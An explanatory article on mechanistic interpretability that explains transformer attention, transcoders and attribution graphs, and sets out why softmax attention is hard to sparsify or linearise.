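# Why softmax attention is hard to sparsify and linearise in mechanistic interpretability

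## How attention works, and what it means to sparsify or linearise a layer

Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out, from a trained neural network's weights and internal activity, which steps lead from its input to its output. Much of this research concerns language models built on the transformer, which alternates attention layers with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). Researchers have a workable method for MLPs. They train a wide substitute layer in which only a few units are active at a time, then trace how those units affect one another using almost purely linear arithmetic. Attention layers are harder to treat this way, partly because of the softmax, the function that turns a layer's raw scores into weights, and partly because of other features of attention's design. Many analyses record which earlier words the model attended to and take that record as given.

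### The transformer and its residual stream

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation, with one stack of layers for the source sentence and another for the output. Language models such as GPT-3 use a single stack to predict each token (a word or fragment of a word) from the tokens before it. The model looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each token in the text. These vectors pass through the layers, and a final matrix turns the vector at each position into logits, one number for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token.

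Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives rather than replacing that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum at a token position the residual stream. They say a layer "reads" from the stream when it multiplies the stream by a matrix, and "writes" to the stream when it adds a vector. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Because layers only add to it, the stream at any depth equals the token's embedding plus everything that earlier layers wrote, so a researcher can split a later layer's input into those parts and study each one. Layer normalisation complicates this a little because it rescales the vector before each layer reads it. Most of that operation can be folded into the neighbouring weights, except for the scaling factor, which changes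 with the input.

An MLP layer works inside one position. With $x$ for the residual stream there, the original version computes

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_2 \max(0,\; W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$$

with the same weights at every position. The entries of the middle vector are the layer's neurons, 2,048 of them in the original model against 512 dimensions in the stream. The function $\max(0,\cdot)$, or ReLU, sets negative values to zero; some later models use a smoother relative, GeLU. No other position appears in the formula, so an MLP cannot fetch anything from elsewhere in the text. Only attention layers move information between positions.

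### One attention head

An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, eight of them in the original transformer. Each head has four weight matrices of its own. Three of them turn the residual stream $x_i$ at every position $i$ into a query, a key and a value, which are much shorter vectors (64 dimensions in the original):

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i$$

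The head then compares the query at position $i$ with the key at each position $j$ by a dot product. The result, after division by the square root of the head dimension $d$, is the attention score:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Vaswani and colleagues divide by $\sqrt{d}$ because dot products grow with the number of dimensions. If the entries of both vectors are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance $d$. They suspected that large scores push the softmax into regions where its gradients are extremely small.

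In a language model a causal mask comes next. It sets the score to minus infinity wherever $j$ lies after $i$, so that no position can draw on the tokens the model has yet to predict. The softmax exponentiates the remaining scores and divides each by their total:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. These weights form the attention pattern. For each query they are positive and sum to one, and to say that a head "attends" to a position means only that the position has a large weight. Finally the head takes the weighted sum of the values, and its fourth matrix $W_O$ carries the result back to the width of the residual stream:

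$$h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

In these formulas, only the mask depends on word order. The original transformer adds a position vector to each embedding. Rotary attention, a popular later scheme, makes the comparison of query and key depend on their relative position.

### The QK and OV circuits

Textbook descriptions concatenate the results of all heads and multiply them by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this equals a sum in which every head has its own slice of that matrix and adds its own output to the stream, so one can study heads singly. They also regroup the weights inside the head. Substituting the definitions of query, key and value into the formulas above gives

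$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^{T}\, W_{QK}\, x_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

where $W_{QK} = W_Q^{T} W_K$ and $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$. (Elhage and colleagues leave out the factor $\sqrt{d}$, which changes nothing of substance.) The matrix $W_{QK}$ defines the QK circuit, the part of the head that determines where it attends. The matrix $W_{OV}$ defines the OV circuit, which determines what the head copies from a position once it attends there.

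Queries and keys are now only intermediate results. Applying the same rotation to both leaves every score unchanged, so a single coordinate of a query has no meaning on its own. Both combined matrices are large but have low rank, meaning that they act on few independent directions. In most of the small models that Elhage and colleagues trained, $W_{QK}$ is a 768 × 768 matrix with rank at most 64.

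The split between the QK and OV circuits causes visible errors in models with a single attention layer. A head in such a model links the token it attends to, the current token, and the token it makes more likely to come next. The QK circuit relates only the attended and current tokens, and the OV circuit relates only the attended and next tokens. A head that attends back to "keep" and promotes both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" must therefore also promote "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". Elhage and colleagues found such errors frequently in their one-layer models.

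The only nonlinear step in an attention head is computing the pattern $A$. Once $A is fixed, the head's output is a weighted sum with constant weights. Doubling $x_j$ therefore doubles its contribution to $h_i$, and a researcher who writes $x_j$ as a sum of parts can compute each part's contribution separately. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment in which the model is run once to record every head's pattern, then run again with the recorded patterns in place of newly computed ones. In a model without MLPs, and ignoring normalisation, the logits of the second run are a linear function of the tokens.

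### Induction heads

The induction head, which continues repeated text, is the best-known example of a head with a worked-out mechanism. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it promotes "sat". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines it by two properties on repeated sequences of random tokens: the head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and it raises the logit of the token it attends to. Two heads in different layers produce this behaviour. A previous-token head in the earlier layer writes information about the preceding token into each position, so the residual stream at "sat" contains a trace of "cat". The induction head forms its key at "sat" from that trace, its query at the second "cat" matches that key, and its OV circuit copies "sat". The induction head's attention pattern therefore depends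 on what another head wrote, and cannot be explained from its own weights alone.

Olsson and colleagues also proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern or task from its prompt. Later evidence counts against part of this claim. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) disabled heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters and found that learning a task from a few examples depends mainly on other heads, whose outputs encode the task. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads while sparing the strongest task-encoding heads did about as little harm as removing random heads. How induction heads work is not in dispute, and they remain a useful test case for any method for explaining attention.

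### Features, sparse autoencoders and transcoders

In 2021, MLP layers looked harder to interpret than attention layers. Elhage and colleagues studied models without MLP layers, and wrote that the GeLU function rules out linearising them as they had linearised attention. They thought the way forward was to interpret individual neurons, but had had little success. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them.

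Researchers therefore turned from neurons to features. A feature is a direction in a model's activations that stands for one interpretable property and is active on few inputs. The usual tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, which *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) was among the first works to apply to language models. An SAE takes an activation vector $h$ and computes a much longer vector $z$, from which it rebuilds $h$:

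$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d z + b_d$$

Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the size of the entries of $z$, so that most entries are zero on any given input. The language model's weights stay fixed. To find out what a feature represents, researchers look at the texts on which it is most active, or add its direction to the model's activations and see what changes.

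An SAE describes a state of the model but not how the model reached it. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the difficulty. Suppose an experiment on one prompt shows that a feature for Polish surnames, before an MLP layer, helps to activate a feature after it. This single measurement doesn't establish whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether there are prompts where the surname feature is active and the later one is not. The effect passes through thousands of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so its strength changes from prompt to prompt.

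Their answer was the transcoder, an idea that others had proposed but not explored in detail. A transcoder has almost the same form as an SAE, but it receives the input $x$ of an MLP layer and learns to predict the layer's output:

$$z(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{enc}\, x + b_{enc}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{dec}\, z(x) + b_{dec}$$

$$\text{loss} = \lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z(x) \rVert_1$$

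The squared term penalises deviation from the original layer's output. The other term penalises the summed activations, and the constant $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between sparsity and accuracy. Transcoders are wide. For example, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses transcoders with 163,840 features per layer for the Qwen-3 models.

Each unit $a$ has an encoder vector $e_a$ (a row of $W_{enc}$), which is the one direction it reads, and a decoder vector $d_a$ (a column of $W_{dec}$), the one direction it writes. Such a unit is of rank 1. An ordinary MLP neuron also reads one direction and writes one, so the transcoder keeps the form of the layer it replaces. What it changes is that only a few units are active at once, and that each is more likely to stand for something recognisable. The arithmetic between layers then becomes short. An active unit $a$ writes $z_a d_a$ into the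 residual stream, and a unit $b$ in a later layer takes the dot product of the stream with $e_b$. The direct contribution of $a$ to $b$ at the same position is therefore

$$z_a\,(d_a \cdot e_b)$$

Only $z_a$ depends on the prompt. The dot product is determined by the trained weights, so it is the same for every input, as needed in the surname example.

Dunefsky and colleagues tested transcoders on three models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. In a blind rating of 50 random features from each method, they found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features. Transcoders also matched or beat SAEs in the trade-off between sparsity and accuracy on all three models, though the team had tuned the learning rate only on transcoders. In a case study of how GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year, a handful of transcoder features recovered most of the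 model's performance, while matching that result with neurons took many more of them. The full transcoder still performed worse than the original layer.

Later comparisons also favour transcoders. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) advised researchers to stop training SAEs on MLP outputs, and in the controlled testbed of *Sparse Transformer* (2026) the transcoder did best on every metric in every configuration. However, a transcoder can imitate a layer well and still misdescribe how it computes. In a joint review by researchers from five organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues note evidence that models store numbers on a helix and add them using trigonometry, while transcoder analyses of the same task find something like a lookup table.

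### What "sparsify" and "linearise" mean

Sparsifying a computation means rewriting it so that only a few units or connections are active on any given input. Three things can be sparse in a transformer, and making one sparse does not make the others sparse.

- Activations are sparse when few units are active at a time, with different units active on different inputs. This is what transcoders achieve. The usual measure is the average number of active units per token.
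- Connections between tokens are sparse when each query gives appreciable weight to only a few positions, so that most entries of the attention pattern are zero or close to it.
- Weights are sparse when most entries of the model's matrices are zero, whatever the input.

A transcoder has sparse activations, but its encoder and decoder matrices are usually dense. Similarly, a head that always attends to the previous token has very sparse connections between tokens, but its $W_{QK}$ can be as dense as any other head's. Researchers can impose sparsity on a finished model, as with transcoders, or train a model to be sparse from the start.

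To linearise is to replace a nonlinear step with a linear one, either for one input or for all inputs. Linearising for one input means finding a linear map that gives the right output on a particular prompt. Freezing the attention pattern does this exactly for the run that produced the pattern, but another prompt would produce a different pattern. Linearising for all inputs means using one fixed map everywhere, which isn't possible for an MLP layer or an attention layer as it stands. Transcoders partly achieve this because the weights between their units stay constant across inputs, though each unit keeps its threshold at zero.

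*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) combines transcoders with frozen attention patterns to draw attribution graphs. Each graph covers one prompt, and its nodes are active features and its edges are their linear effects on one another. The paper compares the linear model behind a graph to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and diverges from it further away. Lindsey and colleagues call the graphs "execution traces". A graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but it does not directly show the model's general method for adding two numbers.

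Attention enters these graphs at a definite place. Let unit $a$ be active at position $j$, and let a head attend from position $i$ back to $j$. The contribution of $a$, through that head, to a later unit $b$ at position $i$ is

$$z_a \; A_{ij} \; (e_b \cdot W_{OV}\, d_a)$$

The product in brackets is again the same for all inputs, and $z_a$ is a feature activation that a researcher can trace further back in the same way. The factor $A_{ij}$ changes with the input, because it depends on the query at $i$ and on the keys at every position up to $i$. It can't be traced back in the same way, because the transcoder equations don't describe how it is computed. Dunefsky and colleagues treat it as fixed and list approximating the attention softmax as future work.

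## Why attention resists the methods that work on MLP layers

An attribution graph treats every attention weight $A_{ij}$ as given because transcoders replace only the MLP layers. Several properties of attention make it hard to train a sparse replacement for the attention layers as well. Some come from the softmax, but others would remain if a different function turned the scores into weights.

### What makes an MLP layer tractable

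The ReLU in an MLP layer acts on each neuron separately. Changing one neuron's input changes that neuron's activation and no other. Once a researcher knows the set $S$ of neurons that are active on some input, the layer is an ordinary linear function there:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = b_2 + \sum_{a \in S} w^{out}_a\,(w^{in}_a \cdot x + b_a)$$

Here neuron $a$ reads the residual stream through $w^{in}_a$, a row of $W_1$, and writes to it through $w^{out}_a$, a column of $W_2$. The formula stays exact until some neuron's input crosses zero. Suppose a neuron's input is 10, and two features contribute 5 each. Removing one feature lowers the activation by 5 and removing both lowers it by 10, as the gradient predicts. Smoother functions such as GeLU blur the boundary between active and inactive, but they also act on one neuron at a time.

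The layer's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs, is the sum over active neurons of the outer product of $w^{out}_a$ and $w^{in}_a$. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, regards this sum as a natural standard form for the layer's weights because it does not depend on arbitrary choices such as the order of the neurons. A transcoder's Jacobian has the same form, with more units in total and fewer of them active, so a transcoder can in principle copy an MLP layer's mechanism unit by unit.

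### Every weight depends on every score

For a single query, write $s_1, \dots, s_n$ for the scores of the tokens it can attend to and $A_1, \dots, A_n$ for their weights. The logarithm of a weight is $\log A_i = s_i - \log \sum_m e^{s_m}$. Differentiating this with respect to $s_j$ and multiplying by $A_i$ gives the Jacobian of the softmax:

$$\frac{\partial A_i}{\partial s_j} = A_i\,(\delta_{ij} - A_j)$$

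where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. Raising a token's score raises its own weight at the rate $A_j(1 - A_j)$ and lowers the weight of every other token $i$ at the rate $A_i A_j$.

Scores of 4, 2 and 0, for example, give weights of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, and the Jacobian at that point is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.115 & -0.102 & -0.014 \\ -0.102 & 0.104 & -0.002 \\ -0.014 & -0.002 & 0.016 \end{pmatrix}$$

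For three ReLU neurons, the same matrix would have ones and zeros on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If the second score rises from 2 to 3 and the others stay the same, all three attention weights change, to 0.721, 0.265 and 0.013. The first token's weight falls by 0.145, although its own score has not changed. The Jacobian gives an estimate of only 0.102 for this fall, because its entries depend on the weights and change with them.

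An explanation of one attention weight therefore also has to cover the tokens that received little attention. As Elhage and colleagues note, the pattern is strictly a function of every token the query could attend to. In *HeadVis*, an Anthropic paper on a tool for inspecting attention heads, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) point out that a head can implement the rule "attend to A if present, otherwise B" by giving A the higher score. If A scores 10, B scores 5 and a neutral token scores 0, B's weight is 0.007. Without A, it is 0.993. B's score is 5 in both cases, so the query and B alone cannot explain the difference. Luger and colleagues had so far studied one query and one key at a time, which they say would miss any logic of this kind. They do not know how often heads use it.

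Each row of the softmax Jacobian sums to zero because adding the same constant to every score leaves the attention weights unchanged. Scores of 104, 102 and 100 give the same weights as 4, 2 and 0. The weights depend only on the differences between scores, so a single score doesn't determine how much attention its token gets. If a query-side feature adds 3 to every token's score, it may be the largest contributor to many of the scores and still have no effect on the attention pattern. Splitting a score into contributions from features therefore helps explain attention only when those contributions are compared across tokens.

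### No weight is zero, and the weights sum to one

Transcoders are sparse because ReLU outputs exactly zero for every negative input. Softmax uses the exponential function, which is always positive, so a finite attention score never produces a weight of exactly zero. Attention patterns contain exact zeros only where the causal mask excludes a token.

The sparsity penalty used for transcoders does not work on attention either. It penalises the sum of the activations, but the weights in a softmax pattern sum to one whether the head attends to one token or to a thousand. Other penalties can push most of the weights down. But Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) observe in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* that naive regularisation of softmax attention leaves small weights through which information still flows. They add gates that produce exact zeros.

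The small weights that softmax gives to low-scoring tokens matter most in long texts. If one token's score is 7 points above each of the others, its weight is about 1,100 times that of any other token. But with 10,000 other tokens, it receives only about 10% of the attention, and the others share the remaining 90%. Cutting all the small weights would remove most of what the head averages over, even though each one looks negligible.

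Because the total is fixed, a head also cannot switch off. A neuron with a negative input contributes nothing to the layer's output, but a softmax head always returns a weighted average of value vectors. It can only come close to contributing nothing by attending to a token whose value vector adds almost nothing. Trained models commonly use the first token of the text for this, and researchers call such a token an attention sink. A head with a weight of 0.99 on a sink is usually moving almost no information.

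*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that some tasks require an attention sink. The proof uses sequences with a start marker, one trigger token at a random position, and random content elsewhere. The model must output the mean of the content so far at the trigger and zero at every other position. In a model with a single softmax layer, driving the worst-case error towards zero forces the start marker to become a sink, with its weight approaching 1 at every position except the trigger. If content tokens kept a fixed share of the weight at those positions, the value matrix would have to shrink their content almost to nothing to keep the output at zero, and the layer could no longer output their mean at the trigger. For deeper models, the theorem guarantees only that a sink appears in at least one layer at some position.

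The task resembles what some real heads do. Ran-Milo cites a head in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the start marker, and another in Llama 2-7B that is active on code and dormant on encyclopaedia text.

Normalisation, rather than the exponential, causes these sinks. Ran-Milo constructs a layer that applies a ReLU to each score and solves the same task exactly, with no weight on the start marker. The proof for softmax also extends to any rule under which the weights sum to at least some positive constant and no existing weight rises when a token is added. Trained language models behave in the same way. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) compares billion-parameter models trained with softmax attention and with an unnormalised sigmoid applied to each score. The measure of how strongly heads concentrate on the first token was 45.11% with softmax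 and 2.46% with the sigmoid. Validation loss was comparable, and adding normalisation to sigmoid attention brought the sinks back.

### Saturation

The rate $A_j(1 - A_j)$ is greatest when a weight is 0.5 and approaches zero as the weight nears 0 or 1. When a head places nearly all its weight on one token, small changes to the scores have almost no effect on the weights, and the head is called saturated.

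In an example with two tokens, the first has an attention score of 0. Two features each add 5 to the second token's score, raising it from 0 to 10 and giving the token a weight of 0.99995. Removing either feature lowers this weight to 0.9933, and removing both lowers it to 0.5.

| Change | Actual fall in weight | Fall predicted by the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one feature | 0.0066 | 0.0002 |
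| Remove both features | 0.49995 | 0.0005 |

The gradient underestimates the effect of one feature by a factor of about 30 and the effect of both by a factor of more than 1,000. Measuring the true effect of removing each feature separately, without gradients, can also mislead, because the two effects add up to 0.013 while removing both features together has an effect of 0.5.

A ReLU neuron also has a flat region, but it is inactive there and contributes nothing, whereas the softmax is flat where a head's attention is most concentrated. *Echo* (2026), a paper on associative recall without a stored cache of keys, shows that the derivative of a head's output with respect to its query contains the softmax Jacobian as a factor, so the derivative vanishes as attention concentrates on one token.

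Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found that saturation causes errors in attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing a component's activation with its value from another prompt. In Pythia-12B, the estimates ranked many queries and keys with large measured effects far too low. In many of these cases, the replacement changed an attention weight considerably, as expected if saturation caused the error. Recomputing the softmax for each replacement removed much of the error.

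Gradients can vanish even when no weight is close to 1. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, write the derivative of an output logit $z$ with respect to a score as

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial s_j} = A_j \sum_{k \neq j} A_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

where $g_k$ is the effect on $z$ of a little more weight on token $k$. If two tokens share the attention and carry similar values, $g_j - g_k$ is close to zero and so is the derivative. Their example has weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on tokens with values 1, 1 and 0. Suppressing either of the first two scores sends its weight to the other token, and the output stays at 1. Only suppressing both changes the output. They compare this to a firing squad, in which stopping one of two soldiers does not save the prisoner. They call the effect attention self-repair and report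 it across all the inputs and language models in their experiments.

### What would remain with another function

Researchers have trained transformers with unnormalised sigmoid and ReLU attention, where each function acts on one score at a time. We can therefore ask which of these difficulties each function would avoid.

| Property of softmax attention | Sigmoid, unnormalised | ReLU, unnormalised |
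|---|---|---|
| Each weight depends on every score | No | No |
| No weight is exactly zero | Yes | No |
| The weights sum to one | No | No |
| A constant added to all scores changes nothing | No | No |
| A large score leaves almost no gradient | Yes | No |

ReLU attention avoids all five. It would still not be as easy to take apart as an MLP layer. To see why, remove the nonlinearity altogether and use the scores themselves as weights. Leaving out the constant $\sqrt{d}$, the head's output becomes

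$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} \left(x_i^{T} W_{QK}\, x_j\right) W_{OV}\, x_j$$

Even without the softmax, attention is not linear in its input. The residual stream appears three times in each term of the output, once each for the query, the key and the value, so doubling the stream at every position multiplies the output by eight.

The attention score is the dot product of a query vector from one position and a key vector from another. If a researcher describes each position by 50 active features, the score is a sum over 2,500 pairs, and each pair contributes only when both of its features are active. It makes little sense to divide a pair's contribution between its query feature and its key feature, because removing either one removes the whole contribution.

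Gradients can also mislead when one input feeds both factors of a product, even without saturation. In an example from Edin and colleagues, $X = 3$ feeds both a query, $4X = 12$, and a key, $5X = 15$. The score is their product, 180, and setting $X$ to zero removes all of it. The gradient predicts a fall of 360, because it counts the full effect through the query and the full effect through the key. Many recent MLP layers also contain a product, since they multiply each neuron's activation by a second, gating input, and Edin and colleagues apply the same correction there. In an MLP, however, both factors come from the same position.

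The pattern then multiplies the values, which adds another interaction. A feature at the attended token may both attract attention and change what the head copies. Suppose it raises the token's weight from 0.2 to 0.8 and the relevant part of its value from 1 to 3, so the token's contribution grows from 0.2 to 2.4. The change in weight alone adds 0.6 and the change in value alone adds 0.4. The remaining 1.2 arises only because both changed. An attribution graph with a frozen pattern leaves out every part of the increase that depends on the change in weight.

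### Heads are not rank-1 units

Luger and colleagues instead argue that attention differs from MLP layers mainly in the size of its units. They give two reasons why MLPs are easier. First, an MLP layer consists of neurons, so a researcher can build a transcoder with the same architecture and hope that its features match the original mechanism. Second, each transcoder feature has rank 1, so a person can describe what it responds to and what it does.

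An attention head has neither of these advantages. Its score depends on two positions through a matrix whose rank can be as high as the head dimension, often 64 or 128. The simplest possible head would have a head dimension of 1. It would compare one direction in the query with one in the key and copy one direction from the value. Luger and colleagues suspect that sums of such rank-1 heads cannot approximate every real head well. If so, a substitute that keeps the form of attention needs units of higher rank, which researchers have little experience interpreting.

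Any matrix of rank 64 is a sum of 64 matrices of rank 1, and the attention scores add up in the same way, but the attention weights do not. Suppose a query matches two properties, each worth 3 points. Token P has both properties, Q has only the first and R has only the second, so their scores are 6, 3 and 3, and the head gives P a weight of 0.91. If each property instead gets its own rank-1 head and the two attention patterns are averaged, P's weight falls to 0.49 and Q and R receive 0.26 each, because P ties with Q in one head and with R in the other. Scaling up the scores in both heads doesn't help, since the ties remain. A single rank-1 head that used the sum of the two properties would rank P first, but it would treat Q and R alike for a query that matched only one property.

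If no nonlinearity followed the scores, a head whose two combined matrices each have rank $r$ would split exactly into $r^2$ rank-1 heads, or 4,096 for $r = 64$. High rank is a property of the head's weights, but it blocks this split only because a nonlinear step follows, and softmax is one of many steps that would have this effect.

*On the Benefits of Rank in Attention Layers* (Amsel, Yehudai and Bruna, 2024) supports the suspicion with a proof. Its target function takes a query vector and several candidate vectors, all of length 1 and with $d$ dimensions, and returns the candidate nearest to the query. One full-rank head can approximate this function to any accuracy, because when vectors have equal length, the nearest candidate has the largest dot product with the query. With heads of rank $r$, the number of heads a layer needs to reach a relative squared error of $\epsilon$ grows at least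 as fast as $(d/r)^{1/\epsilon}$. For very high accuracy, the number grows exponentially with $d - r$. Both bounds hold even with two candidates.

The proof applies to heads that compute their weights with any function of the query and a rank-$r$ projection of the candidates, provided that the weights are nonnegative and sum to one. It therefore does not rely on the softmax, and the same bound would hold if small multilayer perceptrons replaced the dot product.

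The theorem leaves open whether trained heads are hard to approximate at low rank. Nearest-neighbour search depends equally on all directions, so a low-rank head discards information that matters. A trained head may depend mostly on a few directions, which would make it far easier to approximate. Depth can also make up for low rank. Amsel and colleagues show that with a second, nonlinear layer, a polynomial number of low-rank heads is enough for short contexts, though they conjecture that long contexts require full rank.

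Luger and colleagues are unsure how much rank attention behaviours need. They write that most may fit in rank 2 to 6, a range in which researchers have already interpreted features. Others may need close to the full head dimension. If they do, even a complete account of the softmax would leave much of the problem unsolved, because researchers would still have to describe a comparison along dozens of directions at once.

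A polysemantic head also differs from a polysemantic neuron because heads have high rank. A neuron writes in only one direction, so if it serves several purposes, later layers need the outputs of other neurons to determine which one applies. A head can write unrelated results in different directions, which later layers can separate using that head's output alone. A head may therefore carry out several behaviours with or without attention superposition, and a method for splitting heads has to handle both cases.

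### Transcoders can misdescribe MLP layers

This comparison assumes that transcoders capture how MLP layers work. Luger and colleagues acknowledge this assumption in a footnote and say that it is sometimes false.

Olah shows how a transcoder can fail to recover a model's mechanism, using a toy model that computes the absolute value of each coordinate of its input. Two ReLU units per coordinate do this exactly, one for positive and one for negative values, and a transcoder trained on the model finds almost the same units. Olah then repeated one input, with ones in its first three coordinates and zeros elsewhere, so that it made up 5% of the training data. The transcoder then learned a unit, absent from the original model, that responds to that input and reproduces it as output. This lowers the sparsity penalty, because one unit is active where the true mechanism uses three. Adding a penalty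 on the difference between the transcoder's Jacobian and the model's removed the memorising unit in this example, but left some of the other units slightly rotated. Olah describes the note as very preliminary.

The risk grows with cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to the outputs of several later layers as well as their own. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests the method on a small Boolean model whose true circuit is known. The transcoder can replace a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations, which matches the model's behaviour but omits the intermediate steps from the explanation.

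*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) provides a more direct test, using trained language models instead of toy ones. To find out what transcoders add to the neurons an MLP layer already has, it compares those neurons with 13 openly available transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models of 1 to 27 billion parameters. These models have gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two readings of the residual stream, so the paper treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units. When strongly active, each unit responds to roughly one direction. The paper then keeps only the most active units at each token, typically around 50, and trains one linear map per layer to correct the pruned output.

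Transcoders reconstructed the layer's output more accurately, but the pruned neurons did better on KL divergence, which here measures how far the model's next-token predictions shift when the substitute replaces the layer. Without the linear map, the neurons did much worse on both measures. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained that map partly to reduce KL divergence, so some of the neurons' lead on KL divergence may come from that training.

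They also found that many transcoder features have nearly the same reading and writing directions as a single neuron. They call these neuron features. Two-thirds of the way through Gemma 3 1B, neuron features made up 5.9% of the transcoder's dictionary but 57.9% of its activations. In Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37.1% and 82.8%. Neuron features were much rarer in early layers.

To test whether the remaining features match the layer's mechanism, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the transcoder's Jacobian with the layer's, using cosine similarity, where 1 is a perfect match. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the whole transcoder scored only about 0.3. The neuron features alone reached the same score, while the remaining features together reached about 0.05. The remaining features were also less reproducible. When they trained two 32,000-feature transcoders that differed only in their random starting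 weights, about 9,800 features appeared in both, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. With a million features, 22,000 appeared in both, not far above the 20,480 signed neurons in the original layer.

Neuron features also mattered for addition in Llama-3.1-8B, which other researchers had already traced to 28 neurons in one layer. Removing the contributions of the transcoder features that match those neurons cut accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%, and no other features had strong effects.

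Other results favour transcoders. For common two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded most strongly to the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, compared with close to zero for neurons. Neurons looked about as interpretable as transcoder features at their highest activations, but less so across their full range. Some transcoders gave better attribution graphs at practical levels of sparsity. The Jacobian test is also limited, because it measures only the response to very small changes. Olah would not expect even a good transcoder to match perfectly, since superposition should add terms to the layer's Jacobian that are not worth copying. Still, a score of 0.05 for all the non-neuron features together is hard to reconcile with the view that they describe the layer's own mechanism.

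These findings weaken the claim that MLP layers are a solved case, but attention is still harder to describe sparsely. A researcher who distrusts a transcoder can use the MLP layer's own neurons instead, thousands of small units that already work as a sparse description once the weakest are dropped. An attention layer's own units are its heads, which are far fewer. Each head can have a rank of 64 or more and may carry out several unrelated behaviours.

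## Holding the attention pattern fixed, or following its gradient

Researchers can make attention linear on a single prompt by freezing the attention pattern, so that every weight becomes a constant, or by letting the weights vary and using the gradient to estimate how much they would change. Freezing gives exact sums but leaves out whatever determined where the head attended. Gradients include that part, but estimate it badly when a head is saturated.

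Both problems occur in a toy head that attends to two tokens. The tokens have scores of 4 and 0 and values of 1 and 0. The softmax gives the first token a weight of 0.982, so the output is 0.982. Suppose the first token's value comes from one feature, the value feature, and its score comes from another, the key feature. With the pattern frozen, all 0.982 of the output is attributed to the value feature and none to the key feature. Yet removing the key feature lowers the first token's score to 0, which splits the attention equally and reduces the output to 0.5.

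### The local replacement model

The attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues describe a linear model that they build anew for each prompt, called the local replacement model. Its construction has four steps:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, its MLP outputs and the factors by which its normalisation layers divide the residual stream.
2. Put the transcoder's predictions in place of the MLP outputs.
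3. Add to each prediction a constant error term, equal to the recorded output minus the prediction.
4. Treat the recorded attention patterns and normalisation factors as constants.

Normalisation needs the same treatment as attention because each normalisation factor depends on the whole vector it rescales. After the fourth step, the only nonlinear operation left is the threshold of each transcoder feature.

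Between a feature $a$ and a later feature $b$, information can now take many routes. At each layer it either stays at its position, where the residual stream carries it forward unchanged, or moves to another position through an attention head $h$, which multiplies it by $A^{h}_{ij} W^{h}_{OV}$. Leaving out the normalisation factors, the edge from $a$ to $b$ is a sum over all these paths:

$$z_a \sum_{p}\; e_b \cdot \Big(\prod_{h \in p} A^{h}_{ij}\, W^{h}_{OV}\Big)\, d_a$$

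A path that goes through no head contributes $z_a\,(d_a \cdot e_b)$, as for two features at one position. A path through two heads with attention weights of 0.9 and 0.5 is scaled by their product, 0.45. Ameisen and colleagues compute the sum over paths with one backward pass for each target feature, blocking the gradient at the MLP outputs, the attention patterns and the normalisation factors, instead of listing the paths one by one. Their transcoder features can write to several later layers, so the sum also includes the contributions from each of those layers. A feature's incoming edges sum to its input before the threshold.

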